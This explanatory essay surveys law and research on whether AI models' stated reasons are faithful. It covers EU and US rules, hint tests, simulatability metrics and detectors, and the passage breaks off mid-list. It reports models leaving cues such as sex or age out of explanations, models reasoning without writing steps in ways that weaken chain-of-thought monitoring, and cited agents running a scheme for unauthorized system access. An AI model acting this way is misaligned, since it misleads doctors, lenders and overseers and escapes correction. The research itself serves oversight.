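The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found the customer's credit too weak. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it had reached that result,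 and the two sides disputed how much Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A mathematical formula is not enough, because most people can't understand one, and a description of every step is not enough either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. A company that claims a trade secret is not automatically excused from explaining. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

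A sound reason that played no part in the decision does not meet the "actually applied" requirement. But the Court's suggestion about different data offers a practical way to comply, because a company can change the inputs and see whether the result changes. In the heart-disease example, the clinic could test and defend the statement "the answer would have been no if you had been under 50".

This right mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It does not cover a doctor's decision when she weighs the assistant's "yes" against her own examination. It might cover the insurer's refusal to give the younger man a scan, even if an employee signed the letter. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where the lender relies heavily on it.

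Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, which can apply even when a person makes the final decision. If a decision based on the output of an AI system that the Act lists as high-risk seriously affects someone, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help public authorities decide who gets benefits and health services. The younger man could use this right against a public insurer. Ordinary diagnosis is not on the list, so the man over 60 could not use the right against his clinic.

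The wording gives institutions more room than American credit law does, because an institution might comply by accurately describing the system's role and giving its own official's grounds for the decision. But it could hardly call that explanation meaningful if the official had simply adopted the assistant's answer and taken the grounds from the assistant's unfaithful account.

Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it depends on the provisions that define high-risk systems. An institution should therefore check the date in the latest consolidated text of the Act before relying on the 2026 date or assuming a delay.

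### Medical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must serve health professionals and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient. In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the exemption. The new guidance is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but it keeps the condition about independent review, which is part of the statute.

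An assistant that read the patient's raw heart tracing would fall outside the exemption however well it explained itself, because it would be analysing a signal. If it instead read a cardiologist's note that one segment was flat, it might qualify, and the meaning of "basis" would then matter. On one reading, the basis is whatever produced the recommendation. If the recommendation actually depended on the patient's age, a doctor who examined the flat segment would not have reviewed the basis. On another reading, the basis is the medical facts and guidelines that support the recommendation, which the doctor can check whether or not the model used them.

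The FDA's advice fits the second reading at least as well. The agency asks developers to describe in plain language the software's inputs, its general logic, the data behind it and how well it performed in validation. It doesn't set a test for whether the explanation of a particular answer is faithful. Such a test would be sensible for a product that writes a new explanation for every patient, since a general description can't show that one of those explanations is false.

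An assistant that fails the condition can still give recommendations if the product meets the FDA's requirements for devices. The agency authorises devices whose workings nobody can fully explain if there is evidence that they are safe and effective. So for diagnosis, American law accepts proof of performance in place of a basis that can be reviewed, but a lender can't offer an excellent record of predicting defaults in place of reasons.

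### The census case

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected a government decision because its stated reason was not genuine, although the decision itself was permissible. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that the Department of Justice sent its request only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General.

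Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Court, found that Ross had the authority to add the question and that the evidence before him could support doing so. But the Court voted five to four to send the matter back to the department because the voting-rights reason appeared to be contrived. Roberts wrote that the law makes agencies explain themselves so that courts and the public can scrutinise their real reasons, and that this is pointless if judges accept invented ones. The administration dropped the question in July 2019.

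The case supports treating a sound but false reason as a defect in its own right, at least where an institution has to justify itself. The Court left Ross free to propose the question again with a genuine reason. The equivalent for an assistant would be to send the case back for a fresh decision, which is closer to deferring than to a bare "I can't assess this". Nothing in Ross's stated reason showed that it was false, so the challengers had to compare it with what his department had done, much as the clinic had to compare its two patients.

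The analogy is weaker on intent. The Court was dealing with officials who had arranged for a reason and then presented it as the one that moved them. An assistant that points to the flat segment may have generated the explanation a doctor would give, with no aim of hiding the patient's age. An omission in an explanation is poor evidence of deliberate concealment, although we can't assume that AI systems never do anything like it. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that ran a multiday scheme to get unauthorised access to computer systems, including those of the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. Without intent, the case for blaming or punishing anyone is much weaker, but there is still a case for rejecting the reason, because a false reason frustrates scrutiny whether or not anybody invented it.

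Another difference favours the assistant. Roberts accepted that a court may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. If the tracing and the patient's age had both influenced the assistant's recommendation, an explanation that gave only the tracing would be closer to what Roberts allowed than to Ross's account. Credit law is stricter, because it forbids lenders to omit any principal factor.

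Judges also have grounds for restraint that don't apply to software. They presume that officials act in good faith and seldom inquire into their motives, but a clinic has no duty to presume good faith in its AI assistant. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

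### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

These laws bind lenders, insurers and manufacturers. An assistant's default behavior depends more on its developer, and two leading developers publish the principles they want their models to follow.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Anthropic comes close to asking for faithful reasoning. Claude may explore ideas freely before it answers, but that reasoning should lead into the final response and reflect the true reasoning behind Claude's behaviour. Anthropic also wants Claude to hold beliefs with the confidence that the evidence warrants and to admit when it doesn't know something. It tells Claude not to pursue hidden agendas or lie about its reasoning.

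Under the constitution, Claude should make it clear when it won't do all or part of a task, rather than quietly hand over worse work, but it doesn't always have to explain why. Even when a business has restricted what Claude may discuss, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. A doctor who got no verdict on the man over 60 would at least know that she needed another opinion.

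Anthropic also warns repeatedly against holding back. It says that failing to help usually has a downside, even if it is sometimes justified, and that the risks of excessive caution are as real as those of causing harm. It wants Claude to avoid refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms and adding needless warnings.

Anthropic's constitution doesn't require Claude to withhold a recommendation when it can't give a faithful reason for it. The passage on true reasoning describes how Claude should reason, but not what it should do when its account of that reasoning may be wrong. The demand for calibration suggests that if Claude has grounds to doubt that it knows why it made a recommendation, it should express that doubt but can still make the recommendation. The ban on deception doesn't settle the matter either, because a model that gives a false explanation when it has no sign that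 the explanation is false isn't lying in the ordinary sense.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revises often, deals with uncertainty more explicitly. The versions it published in 2025 tell the assistant to express uncertainty when a question goes beyond its knowledge or reasoning ability, especially where the user might act on the answer and a mistake would be serious. They also offer a rule of thumb that ranks outcomes from best to worst:

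1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The ranking supports declining when the answer is likely to be wrong, because giving no answer ranks above giving a wrong one, even a heavily hedged one. It isn't based on the reasons given for an answer. If the man over 60 does have heart disease, a confident "yes" ranks highest even if the explanation leaves out his age, and declining ranks lower.

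The Model Spec's rules on honesty partly fill this gap. By default, the assistant should not mislead users by making false statements or deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It should also be forthright about its knowledge, confidence and actions. A patient's age would change the doctor's understanding of the "yes". But the rule on omissions covers only deliberate ones, and an assistant that lacks an accurate account of its own decision cannot deliberately withhold it. The Model Spec's style advice also discourages excessive hedging and needless disclaimers, so an assistant that attached the same doubts to every explanation would go against it.

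Neither Anthropic's constitution nor the Model Spec directs a model to decline when it can't give a faithful reason. A business could impose this rule itself, because both documents let businesses restrict what an assistant does for their users. For example, a lender could instruct its assistant never to recommend denying a loan unless it can identify the factors that drove the recommendation. The instruction would do little by itself, because an assistant that can't tell when its explanation is false would keep recommending denials and giving reasons for them. The lender would need another way to test those reasons.

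## Measuring how often stated reasons are unfaithful

A lender or clinic that wants to test an assistant's reasons can start by finding out how often such reasons are false. Researchers can't compare a stated reason directly with the true one, so they change a fact in the question and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that fact must have influenced the answer, and they check whether the model's explanation accounts for it. Different tests score the explanation in different ways, so 25% on one test and 30% on another don't measure the same thing.

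### Hint tests

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask the question again with a cue added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch. The researchers then read the model's reasoning, and if it justifies C without mentioning the professor, the stated reason is unfaithful.

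Miles Turpin and colleagues made the method well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put cues in the prompts, either an answer suggested by the user or worked examples whose right answer was always (A). When the cues pointed to wrong answers, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint tests on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

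A disclosure rate covers only the answers that a hint changed, so it doesn't measure how often a model's explanations are false overall. Suppose researchers add hints to 1,000 questions, the hints change 100 answers, and the model's explanations mention the hint in 25 of those cases. The disclosure rate is 25%, and the test has found 75 false explanations. The other 900 explanations remain untested, because something other than the hint produced those answers. Some changes may also be due to chance, since a model can switch to the hinted answer on a second run without being influenced by the hint. An explanation that leaves out the hint is then accurate on that point. Researchers therefore have to estimate how often the model switches to that answer without a hint.

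Hint tests are useful because the researchers know one real cause of the answer, so they can be fairly sure when an explanation omits it. Some hints resemble things that happen in a clinic, such as a doctor mentioning her own suspicion when she asks for a second opinion. But a patient's age is an ordinary part of his record, and a model might treat it differently from a planted hint.

Newer models have also largely stopped following the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore them reliably and that Anthropic retired the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that model's system card, its published testing report, Anthropic admitted that it had no viable dedicated test for faithful reasoning. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. If hints change only four answers in 1,000 and the model discloses the hint in two of those cases, the 50%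 disclosure rate is based on only four cases. Researchers still use the method, and reran it on thirty models in July 2026, but a model that ignores a hint such as a professor's opinion may still fail to mention a patient's age when it influenced the recommendation.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues built a test that doesn't depend on fooling the model. It follows from their idea that a faithful explanation should help someone guess how the model will answer similar questions:

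1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second question that closely resembles the first.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees both questions and the first answer, and guesses how the first model will answer the second question.
4. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation in front of it.
5. The first model answers the second question, and the researchers mark both guesses.

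In the clinic's case, the predictor would probably predict yes for the younger man even without the explanation, because the two records are nearly identical. The explanation about the flat segment would only increase its confidence in that wrong prediction.

The guess without the explanation is essential, because similar questions often get the same answer and a predictor can do well from the first answer alone. An earlier version of the test measured only how well predictors did with the explanation, and so gave explanations credit for what the predictors could have worked out anyway. Mayne and colleagues subtract that part and divide by the room that was left for improvement. They call the result normalized simulatability gain:

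gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose the predictors get 80 of 100 guesses right without explanations and 86 with them. They corrected a net six of their 20 errors, so the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. If they had gone from 60 to 66, the gain would have been only 15%, because they had 40 errors to correct. A gain of 100% means that no errors remain, and 0% means that the explanations made no difference overall. If accuracy fell from 80 to 78, the gain would be −10%, meaning that the explanations made the predictions worse.

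The choice of the second question matters a lot. If it is too different from the first, the predictor needs knowledge that no explanation of the first answer could supply. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model's explanation for answering that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The second question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation may be faithful, but it doesn't help predict the model's answer about the dollar bill. Inserting random words or having a language model rewrite the question causes other problems. When the researchers tried one such rewriting method on breast cancer records, it produced patients with combinations of details that made no medical sense.

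They therefore took both questions from real data. Each pair consisted of two records from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Three of the seven datasets were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and the recurrence of breast cancer. The others concerned income, employees who might leave their jobs, customers' responses to a bank's marketing, and driving dilemmas in which somebody has to die. With 1,000 pairs from each, the researchers tested 18 models from Alibaba, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, using five other language models as predictors. (Some models served in both roles.)

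Explanations reduced the predictors' errors for all 18 models, by 11% to 37%. Larger models did better within Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models, and extra reasoning effort brought little improvement. The main finding also held when predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation meant for users. A clinic therefore can't assume that a bigger model or a longer chain of thought will give more faithful reasons.

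No model could have reached 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. To measure this effect, the researchers asked two models every question many times and calculated the gain for a predictor that always guessed the model's most common answer. That gain would have been 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual gains of 36% and 35%. Randomness explains some of the shortfall, but both models achieved less than half of the possible gain.

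### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

An explanation can help a predictor without revealing anything specific to the model. Most competent readers of a medical record would mention similar signs, and those signs may improve the predictor's guesses no matter who mentions them. The researchers tested for this by comparing a model's own explanations with those from unrelated models. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other models were stronger.

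The gains from the models' own explanations were only a little larger, though, at between 30% and 36% depending on the family, compared with between 28% and 33% for outside explanations. In each family, a model with no access to the workings of the one it was explaining produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The outside explanations could still be true, because two models that reach the same answer may well rely on the same features. If so, a gain of 30% is mostly evidence about cases in which the model decides in a fairly ordinary way.

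Some of the remaining tenth could come from the model's access to its own chain of thought, which the outside models didn't have. Yet the Gemma 3 models, which don't write a separate chain of thought, also showed an advantage. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models may be able to inspect their own decision process to some extent, or may have learned facts about their own behaviour during training. Either could make explanations more faithful, but explanations based on learned facts about a model's usual behaviour would be least reliable when the model behaved unusually.

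### Explanations that mislead every reader

The average gain includes some explanations that do harm. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predictors to the wrong guess. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest rate they list. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since a model that answers at random will sometimes give an answer that none of the predictors guessed, even if its explanation is honest.

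In one of the driving dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men, although by its stated reason it should have continued straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

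The men died in both versions, as we would expect if the model preferred to spare women. A single pair can't establish that preference, but it does show that the principle doesn't fully explain the model's choices. Someone who read only the first answer would have had little reason to doubt the principle, because it is respectable and many people hold it. They also wouldn't have learned that sex might be relevant, because the explanations never mentioned it.

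The evidence is mixed on whether models are least faithful about sensitive matters such as sex and race, as they might be if developers train them not to appear biased. Explanations were least useful on the driving dilemmas, with an average gain of only 6%. On the income questions, however, changing a person's education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, while changing their race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the unfaithfulness they observed came from difficulty in describing how relevant facts combined, not from an attempt to hide bias.

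That conclusion applies to settings in which a model has no obvious incentive to mislead, and the researchers leave open what would happen if it had one. They also tested only questions with two possible answers, mostly about short records. A doctor who asks for a treatment plan gets a much longer answer, and nobody has settled how to score predictions of free text.

### Medical evidence

The results on medical records in this study were relatively good. The diabetes questions produced the highest average gain of any dataset, 43%. The breast cancer questions were less reassuring, because the explanation was 1.8 times as likely to be highly misleading when two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy as when they did not. Differences in the degree of malignancy did not raise this risk, although that factor influenced the models' answers most. So a doctor who checked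 only what the explanation conveyed about the most important factor could still be misled.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured faithfulness more directly, by comparing how much each fact affected an answer with how often the explanations cited it. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. If the model had judged by the qualities it cited, it should still have preferred the 26-year-old. The explanations cited the applicants' traits and skills in more than 80% of trials and their age in more than 60%, but never their sex.

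To do this systematically, the researchers have a second language model list the facts in a question and rewrite the question with one fact changed or removed. They ask the tested model each version repeatedly and record how the mix of answers shifts. They measure the shift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the mix stays the same and grows as the two mixes differ more.

Suppose the assistant says yes to the man over 60 in 90% of runs, but in only 20% when the clinic changes his age to a younger one. The effect of age is then 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. Suppose also that removing the flat segment lowers the share only to 80%, an effect of about 0.04, and that changing his cholesterol has no effect. If the explanations always cite the flat segment, cite cholesterol a fifth of the time and never cite age, the correlation between effects and citations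 is about −0.63, so the explanations tend to cite the factors that mattered less. If they always cited age, cited the segment a fifth of the time and never cited cholesterol, the correlation would be 0.99.

The method can reveal which facts the explanations conceal, which is more useful to a clinic than a single score. A hospital that knew its assistant hid the influence of age could at least tell its doctors to watch for it. But the score doesn't reflect whether an explanation gets the direction of a fact's influence right. An explanation that cited the man's age as a reason to think him healthy would get full credit for mentioning age, even though it had the effect backwards. In Mayne and colleagues' test, that explanation would mislead the predictor, and the error would lower the test's score. Changing one fact at a time, as the first method does, can also miss combinations, such as a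 tracing that matters only in older patients.

Matton and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including on medical questions. They found cases in which the models made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced their answers. All three models are now old, and the finding shows that the problem occurs in medicine but not how common it is in current assistants.

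In a later study, *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) used the same correlation measure, which runs from −1 to 1, to compare models on questions from American medical licensing exams. In their basic setup, GPT-4.1-mini got 92% of the questions right and scored 0.17 for faithfulness. The larger of two Llama models from Meta got 78% right and scored 0.22, and the smaller got 44% right and scored 0.29. The researchers take this as a sign that better answers come with less faithful explanations.

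The data can't support that ranking. The researchers tested the models on only 20 questions, and the 90% interval for GPT-4.1-mini runs from −0.11 to 0.47, which includes the scores of both other models. With six ways of prompting each of the three models, the interval includes zero in 16 of the 18 combinations. The explanations might have had a moderate connection with what influenced the answers, or none. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, the same models scored between 0.61 and 0.68 in the basic setup, with intervals well above zero, so the measure can detect a strong connection when there is one.

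Removing one sign at a time may also be a poor test of faithfulness on exam questions, because they often include several signs that point to the same diagnosis. A model that loses one sign can still get the answer from the rest, so each sign appears to have almost no effect, even if the model used them all. Real patients' records may contain more or less redundancy than exam questions. The safest lesson for a hospital is the one McMillan and colleagues draw, that it should measure faithfulness separately and not infer it from accuracy.

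### What models do without writing it down

If a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing out steps, the model's answer must depend partly on those steps. The chain of thought then shows a reader at least part of how the model reached its answer, which is an advantage over an explanation written afterwards. That advantage shrinks as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out steps.

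The change is clearest in competition maths. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two OpenAI models that had to answer without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 solved 39% of about 900 competition problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 77%. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 64% to 89%. The increase was not universal, and Astra still solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the kenken puzzles, a related number puzzle.

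The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar jump in December 2026. It estimated the difficulty of problems by how long they would take students who are strong at competition maths. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve problems without writing down any steps that would take these students about 40 minutes. The earlier models the institute had tested could solve problems that would take the students at most about six minutes.

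Estimates that cover more than maths are much less certain. The LessWrong post suggests that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people somewhere between eight minutes and an hour, with a central estimate of 19 minutes. Because Astra had nearly perfect scores on too many of the real sets of tasks, the post added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. Without these, the central estimate is two and a half hours. One commenter doubted the assumption and thought that Astra might well solve about half of real tasks lasting two to four hours. The scores on actual problems are better evidence than any of these estimates of task length.

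In another experiment in the post, the researchers added a string of numbers, counting up from one, to the end of each maths problem. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but with 500 of them Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. A plausible explanation is that the model used the extra tokens for more computation, which someone reading the list of numbers could not have seen.

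OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to ordinary progress in training. Developers judge a newly trained model partly by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The researchers found that models with lower perplexity could reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes had the same effect. Later stages of training can also make models better at controlling what they write in a chain of thought. The researchers acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect indicators of how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation between lower perplexity and unwritten reasoning. If the link holds, developers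 can't easily avoid the problem, because lowering perplexity is one of the main ways they make models more capable.

A model that doesn't write out its reasoning could still describe faithfully afterwards what it relied on. But the accuracy of that description would depend entirely on the model's self-knowledge, which seems modest. Mayne and colleagues note that explanations tend to be more faithful when the model needs them to get the answer, and they expect fewer and fewer explanations to be needed in this way. The 18 models they studied all came before GPT-6 Astra, so their results can't show whether its explanations are better or worse.

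A model that can solve the competition problem without a chain of thought can probably already judge a case like the man over 60 without one. His record is a short list of facts and the answer is yes or no, so his case looks much easier. If the model writes a chain of thought anyway, the clinic shouldn't assume that the answer came from it.

### From an average to one answer

If the clinic measured a gain of 30% for its assistant, that would be a net figure, not the share of its explanations that are faithful. Take two assistants for which predictors get 80 guesses in 100 right without explanations and 86 right with them. The first assistant's explanations correct six wrong guesses and make no right ones wrong. The second's correct 12 wrong guesses but make six right ones wrong. Both have a gain of 30%, but a doctor would want to know which of the two she was using.

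Knowing the rate of highly misleading explanations helps only a little. At a rate of 7%, a doctor who read 100 explanations should expect about seven that would mislead every predictor about some similar patient, but she would not know which seven. An explanation might also be accurate about the effect of cholesterol and badly wrong about the effect of age, so whether it misled her would depend on what she used it for. Doctors also may not make the same mistakes as the language models that served as predictors.

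The average might not even apply to her patients. Gains ranged from 6% to 43% across the seven datasets, and for some combinations of model and dataset, the researchers could not distinguish the gain from zero. A clinic that sees mostly older patients, or uses longer records, could have a very different rate from the published one. Running the test on its own records would be well worth doing, but would still give the clinic only an average.

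These tests also detect only the influences that researchers thought to vary. If researchers change age, cholesterol and the tracing, they learn whether explanations report those three, but not whether the assistant was influenced by the order of the two answers or by the previous patient in the conversation. Mayne and colleagues warn that such average measures may not be enough where safety requires a guarantee about the worst case. The doctor needs evidence about the specific explanation for the man over 60 before she relies on it, and detectors for single answers are an attempt to provide that evidence.

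## Testing the reason given for a single answer

An assistant that declines whenever its reason is unfaithful needs a way to check the reason for each answer. Researchers have tried questioning the model again, altering its reasoning, asking another model to judge, and reading the model's internal activity. No existing test can prove that a reason is faithful, but some can show that a particular reason left out something that affected the answer.

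### Asking again with one fact changed

Anyone who can send the assistant questions can run the simplest test. In the heart-disease example, the clinic resubmits the man's record with a younger age and checks whether the answer changes.

A single changed answer is weak evidence, though. If the assistant would say yes to this record 70% of the time at either age, a yes followed by a no would still turn up in 21% of such tests. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) ran into this problem with hints. They took problems that Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, had got wrong and added hints pointing to the right answers. They then kept the cases where the model switched to the right answer without mentioning the hint. When they asked those questions again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them.

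Repeating each question solves this problem but requires many more answers. If a record has 12 facts and the clinic runs the original and one altered version per fact 20 times each, it needs 260 answers. That is manageable when the model gives a yes or no about a short record, but slow and expensive if it reasons at length each time. Testing every fact also makes a false alarm more likely. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, 12 comparisons have a 46% chance of producing at least one. It would be better for the clinic to choose two or three facts in advance, such as age and sex, although it will then miss other influences.

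### Cutting or editing the reasoning

Another approach is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), an early example, tried this on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Researchers now insert mistakes, delete steps, paraphrase the text or make the model answer before it has finished reasoning.

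One common score is calculated by deleting each step of the reasoning in turn, measuring how far the probability of the original answer moves, and averaging the changes. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 90% after four steps of reasoning. If the probabilities after each deletion are 90%, 85%, 40% and 90%, the changes are 0, 5, 50 and 0 percentage points, and the score is about 0.14. A higher score is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning.

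Researchers need labelled examples to check whether such scores work. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains over 1,000 chains of thought that four models wrote in answer to questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts in language-model reasoning read them and marked more than 300 as unfaithful.

Judged against these labels, the step-deletion score tended to rate unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.349, which is the chance that the score rates a random faithful example above a random unfaithful one. Guessing would get 0.5. Among correct answers, reasoning that the experts considered faithful scored 0.23 on average, while reasoning they thought the model had made up to fit its answer scored 0.41. This is probably because a model that can really solve a problem can also fill in a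 missing step, whereas a model that could not have reached the answer unaided depends on every line it has written. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar result for two models, in which removing the reasoning changed the more faithful model's answers less.

Reversing the score doesn't fix it, because the reversed score gets 0.651 overall but only 0.530 on wrong answers, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Even a working version would not show whether the reasoning had left out the man's age, and it would be useless for an explanation the assistant writes after its answer.

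Testing takes more computation as the number of steps grows, and the tester needs the full chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from an edited copy. The deletion score also requires the model's answer probabilities. Shen and colleagues could report results for probability-based tests only on the two models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), not on GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

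### Asking another model to judge

A second language model can read the question, the reasoning and the answer, and judge whether the reasoning is faithful. This takes one extra request and needs only the text. It was the best approach overall in FaithCoT-Bench, though not for every model and subject.

Shen and colleagues scored 11 detection methods, including random guessing, by F1, which combines the share of a detector's alarms that are right with the share of unfaithful cases it catches. A detector that raises 100 alarms, 60 of them right, and misses another 40 unfaithful cases has an F1 of 60. The best judge scored between 68 and 79 on Llama's reasoning, depending on the subject, but only between 42 and 55 on Gemini's.

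Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful reasoning, which may be true, but F1 also tends to fall when there are fewer unfaithful cases to find. On algebra, random guessing had an F1 of 37 for Llama and 14 for Gemini, so part of the drop in the judge's score comes from having fewer unfaithful cases.

Angdembay and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge on 1,303 of the labelled examples and got an AUROC of 0.782. The judge did better when the model's answer was right (0.830) than when it was wrong (0.679), although a clinic most needs warnings about wrong answers.

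The experts also labelled the examples by reading them, which is a more basic problem. Their close agreement shows only that they applied the same criteria. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people can't recognise faithfulness by looking applies to experts too, and *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) similarly warns that human judgements of faithfulness may be unsound. One example concerns whether the word "coma" was originally an acronym. The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concluded, correctly, that it wasn't. The experts marked this as unfaithful because the model had supposedly overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the argument looks consistent, and either way, nothing in it shows how the model chose its answer.

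The experts' most common objection was a skipped step, which accounted for 24% of the signs of unfaithfulness. A skipped step can come from hidden reasoning or from poor reasoning, so a judge that looks for the same signs may agree with the experts without detecting unfaithfulness.

When judges make a mistake, they will typically accept a convincing but false explanation. Angdembay and colleagues describe a case where Llama got a problem wrong, was given a hint, and then wrote a tidy derivation of the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The account of the flat segment would be just as hard to fault.

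### When two mechanisms behave alike

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on tests that only change something and record the response. If two mechanisms respond identically to every change the test makes, the test must give them the same score, because the score depends only on the recorded responses. Neither a better scoring rule nor more runs of the same changes can distinguish the two mechanisms.

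Suppose every patient over 60 in the clinic's test records is also listed as retired. One assistant responds to age and another to the word "retired", but both say they relied on age. If the clinic always changes the two details together, the assistants behave identically, although only the first one's explanation is true. Changing one detail without the other would show which assistant responds to age.

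So the limit depends on which changes the tester tries. If two assistants gave the same answers under every possible change, the doctor could predict both from the same explanation, and the difference between them would hardly matter to her. It could still matter to a regulator who wanted to know which factors a lender had actually considered. To tell such assistants apart, someone would have to examine their internal workings.

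### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to recognise patterns in these numbers that accompany unfaithful reasoning. Probes take little computing power to run, and Angdembay and colleagues did their experiments on two consumer graphics cards.

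The results were modest and inconsistent. On wrong answers, a probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.67, while the evidence for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was too weak to show that a probe worked. On right answers, the probe for Qwen reached 0.70 and the result for Llama was inconclusive. Probes trained on right answers did not work on wrong ones, and probes trained on wrong answers did not work on right ones. Both models are small, and some groups contained only a few dozen unfaithful examples.

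How well a probe detects unfaithful reasoning also depends on its training examples. An easy way to produce such examples is to give a model the answer and tell it to write a convincing derivation. Probes learned to recognise this kind of text in all seven models tested, but Llama's averaged only 0.43 on the wrong answers that the experts had labelled. Probes trained on the reasoning of models that had silently followed a hint did somewhat better, though only for some combinations of model and questions. If a company sells a detector trained on derivations written to order, its impressive test results may therefore be a poor guide to how the detector performs in real use.

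Circuit tracing looks for the internal features that contributed to each word and how they influenced one another. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built a detector on it. The detector works in four steps:

1. It picks the words in each sentence of reasoning where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed.
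2. It traces the internal features behind those words.
3. It builds one map of how the sentences relate from the traced features, and another from the model's representation of the written sentences.
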